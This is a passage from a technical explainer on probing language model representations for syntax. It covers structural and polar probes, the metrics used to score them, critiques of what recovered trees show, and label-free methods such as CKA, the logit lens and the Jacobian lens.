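Each link is a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. "Dogs" is three steps from "sleeps", so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The other five squared distances also match the tree exactly. Because the root is at the origin, each vector's squared length equals the word's depth.

The same construction works for any tree, and a sentence of n words needs at most n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues point out that the directions can be random, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore come close to this layout by placing each word at its head's position plus a random step.

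Ordinary distances can't match the tree when a word has three or more neighbors. "Chased" is connected to "cat", "dogs" and "that", so each of these should be 1 away from "chased" and 2 away from the other two. For "cat" and "dogs" to be 2 apart, "chased" has to lie exactly halfway between them on a straight line. It also has to lie halfway between "cat" and "that", which puts "dogs" and "that" at the same point instead of 2 apart. Squared distances avoid this problem because each neighbor can lie 1 away from "chased" along its own axis, which makes the squared distance between any two neighbors 1 + 1 = 2.

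Real representations only approximate the ideal layout, in which the squared distance between linked words is always 1. Coenen and colleagues found that the average in BERT-large ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

### From distances to a tree and a score

Since predicted distances are rarely exactly 1, Hewitt and Manning turn them into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A program can build it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link to a word not yet in the tree. Suppose a probe predicts these squared distances:

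| Pair | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|
| chased–dogs | 0.9 | 1 |
| cat–chased | 1.1 | 1 |
| chased–sleeps | 1.2 | 2 |
| cat–sleeps | 1.4 | 1 |
| cat–dogs | 2.1 | 2 |
| dogs–sleeps | 2.6 | 3 |

The program starts from "dogs" and adds "chased", then "cat". The shortest remaining link to "sleeps" comes from "chased", so the tree wrongly links "sleeps" to "chased" instead of to "cat".

The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct tree's links that the predicted tree contains. Here it is 2/3, or 67 percent. If the probe also correctly predicted the links for "that" and both instances of "the", the score for the full sentence would be 5/6, or 83 percent.

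*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) warns that UUAS is not enough by itself. A probe that predicted 1 for every linked pair and 5 for every other pair would get a perfect score, even though its distances would not show that "dogs" is farther from "sleeps" than "chased" is. Researchers therefore also report a rank correlation. For each word, it compares the true and predicted order of the other words by distance. In the example, the correlation is 1 for "dogs" but 0.5 for "sleeps", because the probe swaps "cat" and "chased".

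### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with annotated grammar, and tested them on sentences left out of the training. They compared ELMo and two sizes of BERT with baselines that contain useful information about the words but should not contain trees:

| Representation | Links recovered (UUAS) | Distance correlation | Root identified |
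|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Weighted average of those vectors, nearby words counting most | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Those vectors plus an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
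| BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

The word-order baseline shows how high a UUAS can be reached from word order alone. Linking each word to the next recovers almost half the correct links, because so many English words depend on a neighbor. In the running example, the baseline gets three of the six links right by joining "the" with "cat", "the" with "dogs", and "dogs" with "chased". It also wrongly links "chased" to "sleeps".

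ELMo is most fairly compared with the untrained layer, which has the same size and starts from the same word vectors. The 17-point difference between them comes from training. The untrained layer still beats the word-order baseline by 11 points, although Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains of neighboring words with simple deviations.

The map also needed few dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024, but the probe stopped improving once B's output had somewhere between 64 and 128, and adding more did not help. Coenen and colleagues' construction lays out any tree of up to 65 words exactly in 64 dimensions, so a small part of the representation could in principle hold the trees of nearly all ordinary sentences.

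Structural probes recover some grammatical links much better than others, which a single score for all links hides. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored each grammatical relation separately on BERT and four other models. Links inside set phrases and links to passive auxiliaries (such as "was" in "was chased") were among the easiest to recover. Links from verbs to objects were easier to recover than links from verbs to subjects. The link between a noun and its relative clause, like the one between "cat" and "chased" in the running example, ranked in the lower middle, and links between a main clause and a clause with "because" ranked near the bottom.

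Newer models do not necessarily score higher. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports results for 13 structural probes, which recovered between 56 and 67 percent of the links in English web text when applied to the best layer. The 2019 test used different texts and a different annotation scheme, so these results aren't evidence that newer models represent grammar less well.

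### What a recovered tree is evidence of

These results support the claim that a single linear map, the same for every sentence, brings the distances between all pairs of words close to their tree distances. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network trained as a probe would almost certainly recover more links. They chose a linear map because its success is specific evidence of how the vectors are arranged, and because its poor results on word vectors show that it cannot learn to parse from just any informative input.

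In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post about the work, Hewitt wrote that a probe tests only whether a model holds information in a form the probe can extract. He called this a "proxy question" and wrote that a probe doesn't show whether the model has learned the information. As with other probes, success also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

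In the same post, Hewitt ran a small test of agreement using the probe on layer 16 of BERT-large. He used four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. Some of the predicted trees had obvious mistakes, such as "the" attached to a verb, but the subject and the verb stayed close. They mostly stayed close even when he made the verb plural, so the closeness doesn't seem to come just from matching a verb with a noun of the same number. He presented this as an illustration and left a full study to others.

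Hewitt also noted that the model already has the verb in this test, which seriously limits what the test can show about why a model chooses "sleeps". A left-to-right model makes that choice before it represents "sleeps", so the distance between "cat" and "sleeps" cannot be the cause, however accurately a probe recovers it. At most, the model could be using the part of the tree that connects the words so far.

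### One map for many languages

Chi and colleagues applied the probe to multilingual BERT, which learned from text in 104 languages. Across 11 languages, probes trained and tested on the same language recovered 77 percent of the links on average. This was 22 percentage points more than the better of two baselines, one using word order and the other using a model with random weights.

They then trained a probe on ten of the languages and tested it on the eleventh. It recovered 70 percent of the links on average, preserving about 70 percent of the improvement over the baselines. This suggests that the model encodes grammatical structure in roughly the same part of its representations for different languages. Shared word pieces may explain some of the transfer, but it also occurred between languages that share few word pieces.

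French adjectives can come before or after the noun, so the French results show whether the shared map depends on word order. Probes trained on languages where adjectives nearly always come first, such as English and German, recovered 84 percent of the French links to adjectives before the noun and 86 percent of the links to adjectives after it. The map evidently reflects more about adjectives than their usual position.

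Chi and colleagues also examined the mapped difference between each word and its head, B(h_head − h_dependent). These vectors formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object, although the probe was trained only on distances, without the names of the relations. It could not have memorized labels it never received, so the clusters are better evidence about the model than a score on the trained task. Some clusters differed from linguists' categories. For example, adjectives before the noun were separate from those after it, and definite articles were separate from indefinite ones. But the evidence is visual, since the clusters appeared in t-SNE plots, which flatten high-dimensional data and can mislead. A simpler projection showed no clear pattern.

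### Rotating and bending the space

Any linear map amounts to a rotation, a stretching of each axis and a second rotation (counting reflections as rotations). The second rotation has no effect on lengths, so a distance probe doesn't need it. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, use this to split the probe into two parts:

tree distance ≈ ‖ s ⊙ V(h_i − h_j) ‖²

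V is a rotation, s is a list of stretching factors, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The new probe can represent exactly the same distances as the original, and on BERT-large it did about equally well, with a distance correlation of 0.842 against 0.843. It also shows which dimensions matter, because an axis with a factor near zero has almost no effect on the distance.

Training alone drove most of the factors close to zero. The probe for tree distance kept 189 of 1,024 dimensions without losing accuracy. Adding a penalty that favored fewer dimensions reduced this to 76, with nearly the same accuracy. For tree depth, a single dimension gave a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.86 for the full probe. BERT-large therefore has one direction along which words are ordered roughly by their depth in the tree.

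Several tasks can also share one rotation, each with its own stretching factors. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for grammar together with probes for WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning, where "cat" comes under "animal". The grammar and WordNet probes selected no dimensions in common, which suggests that BERT represents the two kinds of information separately. When the probes were trained on random trees as a control, the correlation for distance on the training sentences was only 0.22, slightly below the original probe's 0.24, so the constraint also made memorizing a little harder.

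White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned whether the map should be linear at all. They kept B, and therefore the same number of trainable parameters, but passed the distance through a curve:

new squared distance = 2 − 2·exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the curve flattens. On multilingual BERT, using this curve raised UUAS in all six languages tested, with gains from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. Two other curves gave no consistent gain. White and colleagues speculate that this curve works because it resembles the formula for attention, which also uses an exponential to compare two mapped vectors. If so, the grammatical information is in a form that attention could easily use.

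This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, the new squared distance can never exceed 2, so it separates words one link apart from more distant words but barely separates words three links apart from words six links apart. In English, UUAS rose from 58 to 63 percent while the distance correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Second, White and colleagues used the model's last layer, where linear probes do poorly. Chi and colleagues' linear probe had recovered 80 percent of English links from the same kind of model and worked best on layers 7 and 8. The nonlinear probe may help most in layers where the linear structure has already weakened.

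*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) instead measures distance in a curved space, where the room grows exponentially away from the center, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. Its probes recovered more structure than ordinary ones, which suggests that ordinary probes can underestimate how much grammar the vectors contain.

### Labels and directions

The original distance probe gives the same result for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" if both trees have the same distances. A complete dependency tree also shows each link's direction and grammatical relation.

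*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) adds this information with a second linear map, which predicts each word's relation to its head, with "root" as one of the options. The program starts at the word most likely to be the root, repeatedly attaches the nearest remaining word to the tree, and points every link away from the root. If it wrongly chose "chased" as the root of the running example, it would make "cat" depend on "chased", even if all the distances were right.

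The labelled attachment score is the share of words for which the probe finds both the correct head and the correct relation. On multilingual BERT, the probe averaged 60 percent across 13 languages with 127,000 trainable parameters. A full parser that also retrained the language model, adjusting 183 million parameters, reached 88 percent. The frozen representations therefore contain, in linear form, much but not all of what a parser needs.

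The polar probe, which Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, uses one map for everything. The distance between two mapped words still shows whether a link exists. The direction from one to the other now shows the kind of link. Training adds a second term to the original loss:

loss = distance loss + λ × average over pairs of links of (cosine between the two links − target)²

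The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The target is 1 if the two links are of the same type and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of this term. To classify a new link, the program compares it with the average vector for each relation and takes the closest match, ignoring the cosine's sign. The sign then shows which word is the head.

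On English web text, two links of the same type were more alike under the polar probe than two links of different types about 95 percent of the time. The figure was 80 percent for the raw vectors, 74 percent for the original structural probe and 50 percent, or chance, for a polar probe on a model with random weights. The polar probe's labelled attachment score was 70 percent for BERT-large, 63 percent for Llama-2-7B and 61 percent for Mistral-7B. Its score on Llama-2-7B was nearly twice the structural probe's, although the two probes had about the same UUAS.

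The two parts of the loss can conflict, as in the running example. "Cat" is the subject of "sleeps" and "dogs" is the subject of "chased", so both links should point the same way. If "cat" is at (1, 0) and "chased" at (1, 1), "dogs" has to be at (2, 1). Its squared distance from "sleeps" is then 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 3. Linked words are still closer together than any others, so the minimum spanning tree remains correct for these four words, but the layout no longer reproduces every tree distance. Polar coordinates are therefore a different hypothesis about the geometry, in which long distances are somewhat less accurate so that direction can encode the grammatical relation.

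Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested the probe on 100 sentences with nested clauses, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the probe's output, the words of the main clause kept almost the same layout whether or not another clause interrupted them.

### Trees that are not grammatical

Hewitt and Manning had suggested using the same approach to look for other kinds of graphs. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) applied the polar probe to structures that a text describes: variables ordered by size, objects on a grid, people who help or follow one another, family trees and metro maps. Each text ended with a list of the people or objects in a fixed order, and they took the vectors from this list so that two items could not be close together merely because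 the description had mentioned them in the same sentence.

In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and true distances was about 0.8, and the correlation for relation types was between 0.5 and 0.7. Both were near zero in a model with random weights. The scores fell as the structures grew. For metro maps and interactions between people, the score for relation types dropped by more than half when the descriptions included two more items.

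Structure that a model has to work out seems harder to find. *H-Probes* (2026) applies distance and depth probes to the steps that two 14-billion-parameter models wrote while solving arithmetic word problems. The best correlations were about 0.29 for distance and 0.52 for depth, above the baseline with shuffled labels but far below the figures for grammar. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) extends the method to AI agents that call external programs, where one call may need the result of another. A probe could recover these dependencies, and tests with altered inputs indicated that it tracked the pattern of dependencies rather than the values passed between calls.

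## Do structural probes detect grammar or things that go with it?

Probing studies of grammar usually succeed. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, covers 147 of them and reports similar success rates for very different constructions. But grammatically linked words also tend to be close together and related in meaning. In "The cat that the dogs chased sleeps", a probe might link "dogs" to "chased" because "dogs" is the verb's subject, because the two words are neighbors, or because dogs often chase things. The recovered tree is the same in each case, so UUAS, the share of correct links, can't show which the probe relied on.

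### A parser of the same size

Parsers, programs that produce grammatical trees, existed long before probes. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked what the structural probe adds to them. They built a parser with exactly the same adjustable part, a single linear map, and changed only the goal of the training. The structural probe has to match the tree distance between every pair of words, while the parser only has to make the correct tree the shortest one:

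loss = total length of the correct tree − total length of the shortest tree

In the previous section's four-word example, the predicted distances give the correct tree a total length of 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.4 = 3.4. The shortest tree, which wrongly links "sleeps" to "chased", has a length of 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 3.2, so the loss is 0.2. Once training has brought "sleeps" closer to "cat" than to "chased", the loss is zero, even if the predicted distance between "dogs" and "sleeps" is far from the correct value of 3.

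Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a structural probe and a parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, and led by 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When the researchers instead measured distances by counting links along the predicted trees, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

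The amount of grammar a probe finds therefore depends on its training goal as well as its size. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS because researchers understand it well, and they ask anyone who proposes a new measure to justify it. One justification for the distance correlation is that Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis covers all the distances in the tree, whereas UUAS tests only the links.

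A reviewer objected that the parser is trained on trees, so it can't show that a model's vectors form trees by themselves. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, converted into distances. Their reply seems right, and it means that neither method finds trees without being trained on them.

### Sentences without meaning

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested how much probes rely on the meanings of words. They took English web sentences with known trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings. They left past-tense verbs unchanged, so the running example might become "The blick that the wugs chased florps". The tree stays the same, so a probe that detects only grammar should do equally well.

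The structural probe and the small parser, both trained on ordinary sentences using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, did worse on the invented words. The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, but with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that used context-free word vectors and word positions.

The structural probe's lead was smaller to begin with. One baseline ignores the words and always predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation was 0.580, slightly worse than the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

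Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks grammar. In ordinary training sentences, meaning and grammar point to the same links, so training doesn't teach a probe to ignore meaning. A probe trained on invented words might have done better, but there were too few invented words to train one. The language models hadn't been trained on these words either, so their representations may have been worse. The experiment shows that scores on ordinary text partly reflect meaning, but not how much. Meaning probably doesn't explain the 20-point lead that remained.

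They also point out that undirected trees without labels are a very simplified version of grammar. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with more than a billion when directions and labels are included. Some of the 125 are much more common than others, so a probe can do better by learning the common shapes.

### Which trees count as correct

Linguists disagree about how to draw dependency trees. Universal Dependencies (UD), the scheme most probing studies use, links content words directly to each other. In "The cat near the dogs sleeps", "dogs" depends on "cat" and "near" depends on "dogs". An alternative, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), places function words such as prepositions higher in the tree, so "near" depends on "cat" and "dogs" depends on "near". The two trees share four of their five links, but the SUD tree is one level taller.

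Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes on multilingual BERT and ELMo to recover UD and SUD trees in 13 languages. UD trees were easier to recover overall, by 3 points in BERT's seventh layer and by 4 points when the probe combined all layers. The gap was more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese. SUD trees tended to be easier to recover in Basque, and neither kind was clearly easier in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

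The probes' preference for UD may not mean that language models have learned something closer to UD. The gap between UD and SUD in each language had a correlation of 0.82 with how much taller its SUD trees were, which suggests that probes have trouble with tall trees whatever the theory behind them. The SUD trees are not harder to learn in general. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers that also adjusted BERT, the parsers found the correct head for 89.9 percent of words with UD and 89.6 percent with SUD. The preference may come from the way the models arrange their vectors, from the limits of the probe, or from both.

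A probe can also pick up distinctions that its training trees leave out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In UD, the word for the person who eats is one link from the verb in all three questions. Yet in each of 13 models, at most layers, the probe's distance between the two words was longer in the "expect" question and shorter in the "think" question than in the "see" question. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, since the two words are adjacent in both "he ate" ("think") and "him eat" ("see"). The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on distances of 2 to 3.

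The paper's preferred explanation comes from Noam Chomsky's theory of phases, which divides a sentence into units that the grammar completes one at a time. Another possible explanation is that only "he ate" has an ordinary subject with a tensed verb. The paper argues against this alternative with an intervention, which had all the predicted effects in 8 of the 13 models. Under either explanation, a distance that deviates from the UD tree is not necessarily noise.

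### Distance and depth

Hewitt's small test on BERT-large suggested that a subject and its verb stay close in the probe's space even with several nouns between them. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tests this on a large scale and finds that they often don't stay close. The researchers trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using English web text. They then generated 80,000 sentences, varying the distance between subject and verb, the depth of nesting, and the number of nouns in between.

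The distance between linked words in the sentence had the largest effect on accuracy. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject from the verb by three positions lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 points. Depth in the syntax tree also mattered. For links ten levels down in natural text, a trained probe was only about as accurate as the distances between the raw vectors.

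The running example has one of the constructions tested in the study, a clause inside another clause. In this construction, the probes recovered the inner link ("dogs" to "chased") more easily than the outer link ("cat" to "sleeps"), although the inner link is deeper in the tree. "Dogs" and "chased" are adjacent, and for adjacent words the raw vectors did as well as the trained probes. Recovering this link is therefore very weak evidence that the probes detect grammar.

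In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, which gives a wrong tree. It made more mistakes when the noun beside the verb had the same number as the subject. When a language model predicts the verb, by contrast, a noun that matches the subject makes the correct form more likely, so the probe and the model do not necessarily fail on the same sentences.

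How predictable the words were made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that probes merely detect familiar word sequences. This need not conflict with the results for invented words, because the two studies remove different cues, and a word can be surprising in its context and still have a familiar meaning.

The paper lists several possible causes of the distance bias. Most links in the training text join neighboring words, so a probe may learn to favor neighbors. The models may also store grammar in a curved form that a linear map distorts, or they may not represent some long links at all. At least part of the bias probably comes from the probe, because the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's, although both used the same representations. Both probes still recovered far more links overall than the raw vectors or a baseline that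 used only word positions.

### What makes some relations easier

Vigneaux and colleagues examined why accuracy varies so much between grammatical relations. The distance between the linked words and the diversity of the heads together accounted for between 61 and 75 percent of the variation in each of the five models. How common a relation is does not explain the variation. Clauses with "because" and similar words are about as frequent in their newspaper text as passive auxiliaries, yet probes recover the auxiliaries far more often.

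They measured diversity with a version of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

diversity = −Σ over heads x of p(x) · log₂ [ Σ over heads y of similarity(x, y) · p(y) ]

If a relation has two equally common heads with nothing in common, its diversity is 1 bit. If the heads are "sleeps" and "rests", with a similarity of 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the diversity is only 0.15 bits. For BERT-base, the fitted formula was

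accuracy = 1.045 − 0.082 × diversity − 0.252 × average log distance + 0.163 × spread of log distance

By this formula, accuracy falls by about 17 points when the distance between a relation's words doubles, and by 8 points with each extra bit of diversity. The distance effect is an average, however. Accuracy on links to negation words fell steadily with distance, while accuracy on links to clauses such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies" hardly fell.

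The effect of verb diversity is the more interesting result. If a model represented "subject of" in a fully abstract way, it should not matter how varied the verbs are. Vigneaux and colleagues treat the effect as a measure of how far models fall short of this. That is plausible, but a single linear map may fit varied verbs less well even if the model handles them equally well.

To check whether these patterns came from the treebank or the scoring, they repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences whose words were in random order. UUAS was at most 9 percent, compared with 82 percent for BERT-base, and the effect of average distance almost disappeared. The patterns must therefore depend on what a model learns from ordered text. But shuffling removes both word order and grammar, so this check cannot show which of the two the patterns depend on.

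*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It compares a probe's trees with both the correct trees and chains that link each word to its neighbors. In every model trained on speech, the probe's trees eventually resembled the correct trees more than the chains. In a model trained on non-speech sounds, they resembled the chains more. How close words are in the sentence influences the probe's trees, but that alone would not easily explain these results.

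### Do better trees go with better grammar?

All these studies compare a probe's trees with linguists' trees. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compares the probe's trees with language models' behavior. Manning, who introduced the structural probe with Hewitt, co-wrote the paper. If probes reveal the grammatical knowledge that models rely on, models whose probes produce more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical errors.

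Errors were measured with BLiMP, which has 67 English test sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The test sets cover 13 areas of grammar, including subject–verb agreement.

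Agarwal and colleagues tested 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, RoBERTa and T5. They first subtracted each word's context-free vector from its representation to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then trained three probes for each model on newspaper sentences: the original structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's version with a rotation, and a head-word probe, which predicts the word each word depends on. Finally, they tested how well the probes recovered the trees of BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

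The two scores could be linked because some models have better representations in general, which would help both the probe and the model's own choices. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe unrelated to trees, which predicts the distance between two words in GloVe, an older set of context-free word vectors. They used only pairs with the same part of speech, so that the control would not pick up grammar indirectly. If the control predicted BLiMP scores as well as the grammar probes did, the trees would not explain the link.

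In the regression, each model is one point, and the method finds the straight line that best predicts its BLiMP accuracy from its probe score:

BLiMP accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × probe score + error

The slope b₁ is the expected difference in accuracy for each unit of difference in the probe score. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line accounts for. Adjusted R² corrects for the small amount that any line fits by chance, so it can fall just below zero. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. For single areas of grammar, the researchers corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

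| BLiMP sentences | Probe | Slope | Adjusted R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| All | With rotation | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| All | Head-word | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Structural | −0.108 | 0.007 | 1.0 |
| Anaphor agreement | Structural | 0.165 | 0.268 | 0.019 |
| Irregular forms | Control | 0.287 | 0.299 | 0.009 |

The slope in the top row implies that a model whose probe recovers 10 points more links should be 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP, but the line accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation, and chance could easily have produced it. For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect the tree to matter, the slope is slightly negative.

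The exception is anaphor agreement, the matching of words like "himself" to the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this result is a coincidence, because the control probe was an equally good predictor of irregular forms such as "broken", for no obvious reason. Their suspicion is fair, but the control probe does not explain the anaphor result. When they added it to that regression, the structural probe's slope barely changed, from 0.165 to 0.168.

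A score for whole trees includes many links that are irrelevant to the choice, such as the one between "every" and "vase". Agarwal and colleagues therefore examined the one link that should matter, between "prints" and "aggravate" in the example. They used four difficult test sets, two on agreement and two on question words, and recorded for each sentence whether the structural probe recovered the link and whether the model preferred the grammatical version. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models.

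The probe and the model match when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the probe recovers the link in 60 percent of sentences and the model is right in 70 percent. If their results were unrelated, they would match in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 percent of sentences, so the observed rates look much like what we would expect by chance. The rates are not decisive, because they also depend on how accurate the probe and the model each are. If a model were always right and the probe found half the links, they would match in 50 percent of sentences, but the model would make no errors for the probe to predict.

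Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared sentences within each model. If the trees mattered, the probe should recover more links in sentences where the model chose correctly. They found statistical evidence of this for five or more models in only 8 of the 67 test sets.

### What the null result leaves open

The study is strong evidence against using a probe score as a substitute for testing a model's grammar. Agarwal and colleagues also write that probing does not predict performance on such tests at all, but 32 models are too few to establish that. The top row of the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. If the 32 models were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. For subject–verb agreement, the same calculation gives an interval of −0.51 to 0.16, which makes a strong positive relationship unlikely.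 Many of the models belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Comparing models also reveals little about how any one of them works. Suppose every model needed its tree to choose verbs, and the remaining errors came mostly from rare words. Models with slightly better trees would then not make noticeably fewer errors. Conversely, if larger models had both better trees and better grammar, the two scores would rise together even if no model used its tree.

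The sentence-by-sentence comparisons are the more damaging part of the study, because they hold the model fixed and so avoid this problem. But they test only the tree that a linear probe recovers from one layer. A left-to-right model may have used grammatical structure to find the subject and then kept only whether it was singular or plural. If so, a wrong distance between "cat" and "sleeps" would not affect the model's choice of verb form.

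Linear probes can decode information about which sentence in a BLiMP pair is grammatical, even though the accuracy of the recovered tree is a poor guide to the model's choice. Li and Kim tested their grammaticality probe on the same 67 test sets by checking whether it scored the grammatical sentence in each pair higher. Depending on the model, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13 points below that of the model's own probabilities to 7 points above, and the comparison generally favored the probe more in larger models. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any representations, so their study does not test whether changing the tree inside a model would change the verb.

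## What can be read from representations without choosing a property first?

A probe for the subject's number can only find the subject's number, and a structural probe can only find trees. If the vector at "chased" also held something that nobody had thought to label, neither would reveal it. Other methods need no labels and produce a similarity score, a list of likely words, a set of directions or a few lines of English, depending on the method.

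### Comparing whole spaces

In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a way to compare brain recordings with computer models, which have no units in common. To compare two language models this way, researchers run the same sentences through both, compute the distance between every pair of sentences within each model, and correlate the two tables of distances. The second table can also come from another source, such as people's judgments of similarity or the distances in a dependency tree. With tree distances, the method resembles a structural probe, but it tests the vectors as they are, without a trained map.

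Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith and colleagues made it popular for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). After subtracting each model's average vector, let K_ij be the dot product of the vectors for inputs i and j in the first model, and L_ij the same in the second:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

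A score of 1 means that the two tables are identical except for a scaling factor. Rotating a model's whole space doesn't change the score, which is useful because two models trained from different random weights won't necessarily use the same axes.

Suppose model A represents "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs" with two numbers. The first is +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and the second is +1 for cat and −1 for dog. Model B has only the first number. The three sums are 16, 32 and 16, so CKA is 16 / √(32 × 16) = 0.71. If model A's first number were three times as large, CKA would rise to 0.99, even though model B still doesn't distinguish cats from dogs. CKA can therefore be high when one model lacks a property that the other represents, if that property accounts for little of the variance in the other's representations.

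CKA also does not identify what two models have in common. Barez and colleagues say it is mainly used to test whether independently trained models converge on similar representations, and they contrast this with finding the particular features that a round of training added.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's output layer to a vector from the middle of the model:

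scores = softmax( W · norm(h) )

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. This assumes that the remaining layers don't change how the vector encodes information. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, since each layer only adds to the vector, but it becomes less reasonable at earlier layers.

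The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) first passes h through a map, Ah + b, trained separately for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This training needs no human labels because the target is the model's own output. But according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, this target means that the tuned lens tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps and show the final answer.

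That paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses cause and effect instead of a fit to the output. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it lists how much each number in the last layer's vectors changes when a number in h changes slightly. The researchers computed it on a thousand prompts and averaged over the prompts, the position t of the vector and every position t′ from there on:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

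scores = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

If a vector h is (2, 1), and the output layer takes the score for "sleep" from the first number and the score for "sleeps" from the second, the logit lens ranks "sleep" first. If the later layers generally swap the two numbers, J swaps them too, so Jh is (1, 2) and the Jacobian lens ranks "sleeps" first. Because the average in J includes later positions, the Jacobian lens's top words are those the vector tends to make the model produce at some point, not necessarily as the next word.

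In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently calculating 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" in intermediate layers, then "seven", and finally the rest of "crookedly". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a test where the correct answer was known. A small transformer was trained on sequences generated from three hidden variables, and the lens found directions for them without labels.

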